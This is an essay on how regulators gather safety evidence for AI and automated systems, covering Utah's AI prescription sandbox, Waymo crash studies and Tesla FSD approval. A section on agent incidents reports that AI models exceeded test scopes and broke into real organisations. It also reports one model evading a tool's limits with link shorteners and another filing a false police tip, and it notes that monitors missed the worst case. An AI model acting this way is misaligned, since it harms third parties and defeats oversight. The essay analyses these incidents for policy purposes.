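Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox. The office can agree to relax a rule for one company for a limited time, but the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The office's director, Zach Boyd, says the sandbox is for products that current law forbids or treats ambiguously, where a company can argue that legislators probably never meant to block them (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription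 refill pilot program in Utah*). Smith made a similar argument about traffic codes, but in Utah officials decide whether to accept it, and any exception is temporary.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) leaves the ban on unlicensed practice in force. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce the ban against Doctronic's AI prescription renewals while the company keeps to the terms. This is enforcement discretion by contract, and either side can end it at any time for any reason. The division also promises not to discipline doctors for being the "named prescriber" on the renewals. A licensed person's name therefore still goes on the prescription, even in the later stages, when no doctor has to see a renewal before it goes out.

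The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If nothing seems wrong, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and the agreement limits it to a list of about 190 medicines. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a doctor.

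Human review loosens in three stages:

- for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy;
- for the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards;
- after that, doctors review a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent.

Each month Doctronic must report how many requests its system accepted and refused, how many of these a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also pass on complaints, redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases, and any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". This last duty is limited because the agreement does not require the company to follow up with its patients. If a patient has a stomach bleed and goes to a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic, the company may never find out.

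### What the first months showed

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information, and a second doctor then reviewed each case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97 percent of cases.

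The 91 percent figure is more useful because only disputed renewals went to a second doctor, whose review could raise the score but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Boyd's office has since begun an independent review. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had noted that the original plans lacked one.

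The other 28 percent of cases went to doctors, who considered 31 percent of these referrals overcautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would make the system more convenient, but the doctors would not have checked the tuned version.

*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible standard, since doctors do disagree about renewals. But agreement shows only that a doctor who read the same answers would have made the same decision. If a patient forgets to mention failing kidneys, both the doctor and the system will probably approve the drug.

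After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A third-party report on attempts to make the system misbehave had identified weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages.

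Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in stage one, so the system had not yet sent a renewal to a pharmacy on its own authority. The agreement runs for 12 months from its signing in October 2025, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and more than two months had passed before the launch. Utah seems to have noticed the problem, because a later contract with a company called Nolla Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), starts the 12 months only when customers can use the product.

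### What the doctors objected to

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot after it had started. On 20 April 2026, eleven of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgment, and that patients who renew without one may stay on the wrong treatment for years. The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor still approved every renewal, and complained that the members had acted outside a public meeting.

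The American College of Physicians also opposes prescription renewals that no doctor reviews at the time. Another objection is that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in for a check-up, and automatic renewal removes that reason.

The strongest reply is that ordinary prescription renewals are often no more careful. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that a covering doctor often approves a queue of requests with little individual review. Most states, including Utah, let pharmacists give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The office used these comparisons to reject a rule requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record. It proposed instead that the company only recommend sharing the record and note why patients decline.

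The memorandum also concedes that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, while Doctronic has only typed answers and a pharmacy record. The pilot covers only long-term illness, where recent test results matter most.

The office accepted several of the doctors' specific concerns. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals, because the system was in practice exercising clinical judgment. Texas lets a disclaimer take software outside the licensing law, whereas Utah treated Doctronic's disclaimer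 as incompatible with the permission the state had granted.

In October 2026 Utah added three pilots that could eventually run without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). One covers first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026), whereas Doctronic's agreement had ruled out new prescriptions. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, had warned of this kind of expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. The state was evaluating about 40 more proposals when Doctronic's system had not yet renewed any prescriptions without supervision.

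### The federal device rules

Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, and Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that Doctronic's system meets the agency's definition of a device. A 2016 statute exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it advises a health professional who can check its reasoning. That exemption might cover a system that sends every recommendation to a doctor, but it does not cover one that questions a patient and sends the prescription itself.

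Doctronic and Utah reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, and Bressman reasonably takes the bill as a sign that current law is unsettled.

The FDA openly uses enforcement discretion for some low-risk health apps, such as those that help patients track a condition. It has not extended this policy to Doctronic, and had not commented publicly on the pilot when Bressman wrote in April. A *New England Journal of Medicine* article quoted by Public Citizen predicts that if the agency does not act, "nothing will happen". An FDA spokesperson said in July that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). Doctronic therefore has a written promise from the state, but at the federal level it relies on inaction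 that a later administration could reverse.

### Illinois says no in so many words

Illinois legislated on AI therapy without waiting for a dispute about whether a chatbot practises therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. They may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations or detect clients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000.

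The act exempts self-help material, peer support and religious counselling. A company can therefore still offer an AI companion for grieving users, provided that it does not present this as therapy. The act has changed the boundary between informing and practising, but regulators still have to decide case by case where it falls.

Illinois has no equivalent of Utah's waiver for AI therapists, so this default deny works as a ban. The ban protects people in crisis from software that nobody has shown to be safe. It also prevents Illinois from learning, through supervised use in the state, whether such software could help the many people who cannot get a therapist.

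### Utah's sandbox for legal services

Utah's Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened a separate sandbox in August 2020. Companies with non-lawyer owners, and trained people who were not lawyers, could sell legal services under a new office's supervision. The court planned to run the sandbox for two years and later extended it to seven.

The office looked for three kinds of harm: a wrong or unsuitable legal result, a right the client failed to use because of ignorance or bad advice, and a service the client did not need. Participants reported selling tens of thousands of services over the first few years, with roughly one harm-related complaint for every several thousand.

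This ratio is better evidence than Arizona's record on Uber because it has a denominator. But it counts complaints, and clients often cannot recognise bad legal advice. A tenant whose adviser overlooked a defence to eviction may never learn that the defence existed. The ratio also has no good baseline, because bar associations count complaints against lawyers but not the services those lawyers sell. It is decent evidence against widespread, obvious abuse, but poor evidence about the quality of the advice.

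It is even weaker evidence about AI. Most participants were law firms with outside investors, or companies that employed lawyers or trained staff, and few if any let software advise clients without a person involved. Rasa Legal, one of the better-known participants, uses software to work out who can clear a criminal record, but people help its clients through the process. Much of the record also predates ChatGPT.

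The court has since narrowed the sandbox. It moved the office to the Utah State Bar, the lawyers' own organisation, and now expects participants to reach people who would otherwise lack legal help. The number of participants has fallen from several dozen to about a dozen.

### Did ChatGPT practise law?

In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. A woman had settled a disability claim against the insurer, then changed her mind. According to the complaint, ChatGPT encouraged her to doubt her lawyer's advice, and she used it to draft many filings to try to reopen the case. Nippon alleges that this amounted to OpenAI practising law without a licence. It is seeking the cost of responding to the filings, plus $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit.

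Nippon's case rests on how specific the help was. ChatGPT allegedly assessed one woman's dispute and wrote documents for a court, as a lawyer does, whereas Dacey sold a book of forms to the public.

On the other side, people may represent themselves, and they may use a library, a search engine or a word processor when they do. The woman signed and filed the papers, and the court could penalise her for frivolous ones. OpenAI's usage policies forbid tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved, though such a term does little if the product gives the advice anyway. A ruling for Nippon would be hard to confine to law, because the same chatbot routinely answers medical questions. It would also be odd for an insurer to benefit from a rule meant to protect clients from incompetent advisers, when the supposed client is its opponent.

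### Whom the licence protects

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, told the Associated Press that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Some of this suspicion of licensed professions is justified. When shops in North Carolina began whitening teeth cheaply, the state's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering them and others to stop. The dental statute did not mention whitening. Most of the complaints behind the letters came from dentists, and few alleged harm to customers. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by practising members of the profession it regulates was not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervised it.

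Utah's doctors also have something to lose, but their objections were more specific than the dentists'. The board's chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. Flecainide had stayed on the list after the state's own experts reviewed it. The office proposed removing it only after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public, and officials could not have discovered those concerns by asking who profits.

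Even if the board's objection is sound, the board does not weigh the risk to patients without a doctor in its letter. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults lack a primary care provider. Without a hurried AI renewal, they may get no pills at all. Boyd's office has now formed a joint working group with the board and asked it to help assess new proposals. This gives the state expertise that it lacked in January, but the advisers' profession would compete with the products they are judging.

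## Which default produces better evidence of safety?

In Utah's pilot, doctors review every AI prescription renewal for the first 250 patients. Even a system that seriously harmed one patient in 100 on average would have about an 8 percent chance of getting through those 250 patients without seriously harming any of them.

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and no trial affects the next, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a value close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For Utah's 250 patients, the bound is 1.2 percent, or one patient in 83.

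The amount of testing needed grows quickly for rarer harms. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock examined how far driverless cars would have to drive before their safety could be demonstrated. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before we could be 95 percent confident that it does no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

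Showing that the cars are better than people takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles. It also criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

The same calculation applies to AI agents. Showing that an agent misdirects fewer than one payment in 10,000 takes about 30,000 payments without an error, and showing fewer than one in a million takes about 3 million. At fifty invoices a month, the joinery would need fifty years to make 30,000 payments. A supplier with 10,000 customers of that size would see 3 million payments in six months, so only the supplier can learn the error rate.

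But the supplier learns of errors only if customers notice and report them. If customers notice and report half, 3 million payments without a complaint support an upper bound of one error per 500,000 payments, twice as high as the simple rule gives.

This limits what default deny can achieve. A regulator cannot ask for 3 million real payments from an agent that may not yet make any. The maker can run the agent on simulated invoices, but those contain only the frauds that the testers thought of. Testing before release works much better for common failures, because they show up in a small number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

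### When one trial tells you little about the next

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent and that the system stays the same, and both assumptions often fail for software. If the supplier updates the model behind the joinery's agent in March, the payments the agent made in February are evidence about a different product. Anthropic built a simulated version of a test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did better here, but an old version's clean record doesn't guarantee that the next version will be as good.

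Another problem is that copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human bookkeepers make different ones, which partly average out. Ten thousand copies will tend to fall for the same forged invoice, and a fraudster who finds one that works will send it to all of them. Thirty thousand payments to a few hundred familiar suppliers may therefore provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent tests.

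Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs involved unauthorised access to real organisations, or about one in 23,500. These failures clustered, with four of the six coming from a single exercise in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. AISI's rate was one run in five, but AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, while most of Anthropic's runs were presumably sealed off as intended. The rate depends so much on the situation that neither figure is the model's overall failure rate.

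### Who gathers the evidence, and when do they stop?

Collecting evidence costs money, so a company has reason to stop once it can sell its product. *Regulation with experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models this in two phases. Before release, the company pays for experiments. After release, everyone keeps learning as people use the product, possibly at a different speed.

In the model, *q* is the probability, given the evidence so far, that the product is good. If *q* falls to a threshold *A* during the experiments, the company abandons the product. If it rises to a threshold *R*, the product goes on sale. If it later falls to a threshold *W*, the product comes off the market.

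For example, suppose an invoice agent is either good, misdirecting one payment in 10,000, or bad, misdirecting one in 1,000, and nobody knows which, so *q* starts at 50 percent. After 3,000 payments without an error, *q* is about 94 percent. One misdirected payment lowers it to 60 percent, and a second lowers it to 13 percent. With *R* at 90 percent and *W* at 20 percent, the agent would go on sale after about 2,400 clean payments, stay on sale after its first error and be withdrawn after its second.

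A company left to itself will usually set *R* and *W* too low, since it earns the profits while other people bear much of the harm. A regulator can correct this by setting *R* under an approval regime or *W* under a withdrawal regime. Under liability, the company chooses all three lines but pays for the harm. Henry and colleagues conclude that approval should be lenient whenever a regulator uses it. They would remove liability for activities that greatly benefit outsiders, because liability would discourage those activities, and keep it for activities with small outside benefits, where companies might otherwise experiment too much. Strict approval may also lead a company to drop a useful product, because the company has to pay for the experiments.

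Lenient approval depends on being able to withdraw the product later. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become clear only once they are under way, when they are hard to undo. A merger, for example, is hard to reverse once the companies have combined their factories. They find that a regulator should sometimes promise not to review an activity again. Using an AI agent is easy to reverse in some ways but not in others. The joinery can switch its agent off in a minute, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster, and switching the agent off is no longer easy if the owner has let the bookkeeper go.

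Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that a tax on harmful AI falls short because developers and regulators disagree about the risks, and the regulator cannot see what developers really expect. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox, then use the sandbox results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Utah is trying something similar. A sandbox should reveal harms that show up in a few hundred cases, but one small enough to be safe is usually too small to reveal rarer harms.

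All these models assume that unfavorable evidence reaches the decision-maker. In practice, that depends on what someone has to record and report.

### What car regulators collected

Each year, California's permit holders had to report their test miles and certain takeovers, known as "disengagements". For 2018, Waymo reported one disengagement about every 11,000 miles and Apple reported one about every 1.1 miles. Apple's cars were probably worse, but hardly 10,000 times worse. The rates are hard to compare because each company chose its own roads and had a good deal of say over which takeovers counted.

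A company could also improve its figure by testing on easy streets or by encouraging its drivers to wait a little longer before taking the wheel, which the Tempe crash had shown to be dangerous. By 2020, Waymo and Cruise had both publicly dismissed disengagements as a measure of safety. The reporting duty also applied only to testing, so it ended for a car once the company moved it into commercial service under a different permit.

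California's collision reports were more useful, since companies had to file one within ten days of any crash during testing, however minor. But they were hard to compare with human records, because people usually don't report minor crashes such as a bumper tapped at a red light.

In June 2021 the federal regulator, NHTSA, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and crashes involving driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. The order applied in every state, whether or not the state required a permit, and it did not change self-certification. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them.

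The first ten months of such reports were easy to misread. Companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas and 90 in Hondas. Tesla's cars sent crash data to the company automatically, whereas Honda relied mostly on customer reports. Tesla also had many cars using driver assistance. NHTSA did not require companies to report miles driven, so nobody could turn the counts into crash rates, and the agency warned against comparing manufacturers.

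California had therefore collected miles along with a poor measure of failure, while NHTSA had collected a good measure of failure without the miles.

The reliability of crash reports also depends on the companies that write them. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in 2025. It gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and stopped requiring reports of minor driverless crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and of driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a car needed towing. These changes cut paperwork, but a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may reflect the new thresholds.

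### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Researchers at Waymo, led by Kristofer Kusano, combined the two kinds of record in a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, taking crashes from the federal reports and miles from the company's published figures. The study covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The researchers compared the resulting crash rates with human crash rates for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places.

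Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent). Intersection crashes that set off an airbag fell by 91 percent (76 to 98 percent). Overall, injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes were all significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers insured in the same areas. Compared with people driving recent-model vehicles, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer. Claims are a useful cross-check because they do not depend on whether anyone called the police.

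People have reasonable objections to these studies. Waymo employees wrote the first and helped write the second, and no regulator audited the miles. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so researchers have to adjust the human rate upward, and a larger adjustment makes Waymo look better. The human average also includes drunk, exhausted and teenage drivers, so a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional might want a stricter comparison.

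These objections could shrink the effect, but they probably could not eliminate an intersection reduction of 87 percent or more. The federal crash reports are public, so anyone can check the counts. The studies do not yet cover enough miles to settle the question of deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would have proved little.

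Waymo has since grown to roughly 3,500 cars. If each drove 150 miles a day, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 17 months. This supports the claim that only real use produces enough evidence about rare harms, though much of Waymo's driving took place in California with the state's permission.

### What AI companies disclosed about their agents

AI agents have no equivalent of the federal crash order, and in 2026 most of what outsiders know about their failures comes from companies that chose to publish it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government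 agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and wrote in a Philadelphia police form that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

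Anthropic found out on 28 September, 72 days later, according to TechCrunch. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, though Anthropic's own note gives 8 October. The police had not known about the tip until then, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in their records, marked as spam.

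A car crash leaves a wreck and usually a witness, but a false tip from an AI agent looks like one from a person. The police could not have reported the tip as an AI incident, because only Anthropic's logs showed that an AI had written it.

Detection was slow in the more serious cases too:

| What happened | When | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July 2026 disclosure, after four and a half days of activity | Hugging Face itself |
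| Claude models broke into three organisations during security tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties during a similar test | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, on 28 September |

Hugging Face caught an intruder that took roughly 17,600 autonomous actions, largely by using its own AI defences, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that the intruder was OpenAI's agent. Anthropic began searching its own tests two days later and found three break-ins the next day, dating back to April. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic found these break-ins because Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agent.

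Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained the January incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic already had the logs, but according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact. It has since added a monitor that blocks actions like those in the January incident as they happen.

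Anthropic's first explanation was also too generous. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. One type of monitor would have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed the problem either.

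Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this and for giving METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. Other companies have disclosed less readily. Google's Gemini guessed its way into three companies' websites in May, and Google said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to a Verge report summarised by Bot Mutiny. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six incidents in September and began a new process for reporting safety problems internally. Nobody can use these disclosures to compare the companies, because a company that searches harder will find more incidents.

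### Does a reporting duty matter more than the default?

Waymo's record is a fairly clean test of the two defaults. Arizona let the company operate without a special permit and California made it apply for one, but a federal order required crash reports in both states. The evidence on Waymo's crashes is about as good in Phoenix as in San Francisco. Arizona had collected no safety information from Uber or anyone else before the order, so the reporting duty improved the evidence there without any change in the default.

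The FAA's neglect of drone reports showed that default deny doesn't guarantee useful evidence either. The claim that default allow produces better evidence holds up well for failures in everyday use.

The claim is weaker for failures that are common enough to find before release. A regulator that can withhold permission can require independent tests like AISI's before a product is released. A reporting duty would reveal the same failures only after they had affected people. Some pre-release tests of agents take place anyway, but the companies decide which outsiders get access and which safeguards are switched off for them.

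A reporting duty for agents would also need better design than the early ones for cars. It should fall on whoever holds the logs, since victims often cannot tell that an agent was involved. It should require a count of the tasks the agents performed and a search of the logs, because a company that reports only what it notices has a reason not to look. A deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would not have shortened the 72 days that passed before Anthropic found the false tip.

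California already requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a false murder tip that ended up in a spam folder would not count. The state also expects developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty under the statute.

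## How much does default deny slow deployment, and what does the delay cost?

Tesla sells a system that steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions on ordinary streets while a driver watches. It reached its first American customers in October 2020 and its first European customers in April 2026. Tesla called it Full Self-Driving (FSD) until late 2026, when it adopted the name Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Tesla sold much the same cars on both continents, but Europe required approval before release and the United States did not. The gap of five and a half years overstates what Europe lost by requiring approval, because for much of that time Tesla's software probably could not have met the requirement.

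### Self-certification and type approval

An American carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards before selling them. According to NHTSA, those standards cover only a relatively small part of a vehicle. None dealt with software that drives under a person's supervision, so Tesla could send its version as an update to cars it had already sold. But no vehicle or part may pose an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covers it, so the agency can investigate a suspected defect and seek a recall.

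Tesla has since used self-certification more boldly. On 3 September 2026 it began carrying passengers in Austin in Cybercabs with no permanently attached brake pedal, steering wheel or mirrors, after certifying that they met all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), partly to find out how far Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply, and the cars are carrying passengers while the audit continues. Google had instead asked the agency first, in 2015, and learned that its car would fail the brake standard. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would make makers document why their automated cars are safe, but Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that it would not require prior approval.

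Under European type approval, a carmaker takes its design to a national authority, which tests it against technical rules. Approval in one EU country normally lets the maker sell in all 27. Many of the rules come from a United Nations forum in Geneva, including Regulation 79 on steering, which listed the automated functions a car could have. It allowed a car to keep its lane while the driver held the wheel, and to change lanes on motorway-type roads when the driver asked. A left turn at a city junction was not on the list, so for years Teslas in Europe had a reduced version of the company's driver assistance.

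UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, gave supervised driving systems fuller rules but still did not cover everything Tesla's product does. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that Tesla combines hands-off driving with manoeuvres the car starts by itself on urban and rural roads. ETSC says this goes beyond even the next revision of the regulation.

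Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets a national authority approve new technology that does not fit the existing rules, if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. The approval is provisional and at first holds only in that country. Other countries may recognise it or wait for a vote, which passes only if at least 15 member states with 65 percent of the EU's population support it. A failed vote would invalidate the national approvals already granted, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, notes that Ford had already used Article 39 for hands-free driving on motorways. Article 39 makes Europe's default deny less strict than New York's, where a company has to persuade the legislature.

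### Where the five and a half years went

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Official review before release | None | More than 18 months, by the Dutch authority |
| First customers | October 2020 | April 2026, in the Netherlands |
| Open to every buyer | November 2022 | Depends on a vote on 15 December 2026 |

RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. The testing therefore began at about the time Regulation 171 took effect, some four years after the American release. Article 39 had been available throughout those four years, because the law containing it took effect in September 2020. To use it in 2020, Tesla would have had to show that its software at the time was at least as safe as the rules required, and it is hard to see how it could have.

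RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of its own testing on tracks and public roads, along with data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla found the review excessive, pushed RDW to scale it back and objected to a bill of €365,000. The bill was trivial for a company of Tesla's size, so the review's main burden was the time it took.

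Other countries then moved at very different speeds. Lithuania and Estonia recognised the Dutch approval within seven weeks, and Belgium and Denmark did so on 10 June (ETSC, 2026). Slovenia followed without running its own tests (The Next Web, *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD*). Finland had raised concerns about speeding. On 3 November RDW approved a cut in the margin by which the car could exceed the speed limit, from 50 percent to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*), and Finland approved the system by 11 November.

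The committee that decides for the whole EU met twice without voting, and The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that it then postponed its December meeting by two weeks. France, which had said it would oppose the system in its earlier form, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. ETSC complains that the committee is setting European policy on hands-off city driving in private, with no formal way for outsiders to contribute.

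### What happened on American roads in the meantime

American customers had the system years earlier, but it had faults. In February 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because the software let them roll slowly through stop signs. A year later it recalled about 363,000, partly because they could go straight from a turn-only lane. Tesla fixed both problems with software updates.

In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*) after 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most reports involved cars running red lights, several at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, or moving into oncoming lanes. Some involved cars going straight from turn-only lanes, which the 2023 recall was meant to stop.

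The agency had begun another investigation in October 2024, into crashes in glare, dust and other poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that the system failed to detect that its cameras could not see properly, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla reported the fatal crash to the agency seven months after it happened, and started work on an update the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency suspects it has not heard of every crash, because of gaps in how Tesla labelled its data.

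NHTSA then moved to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026). In July it was still asking Tesla for information. The first stage of this investigation took 17 months. RDW's review ran over almost the same period and took slightly longer. During that time no Dutch customer could drive with the system, while more than two million American cars were equipped with it.

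These counts don't show whether the system is more dangerous than an ordinary driver. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) relied on partly redacted federal records. Even an unredacted record that the system was "engaged" may mislead. In another fatal crash, investigators found that the driver had overridden the software (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

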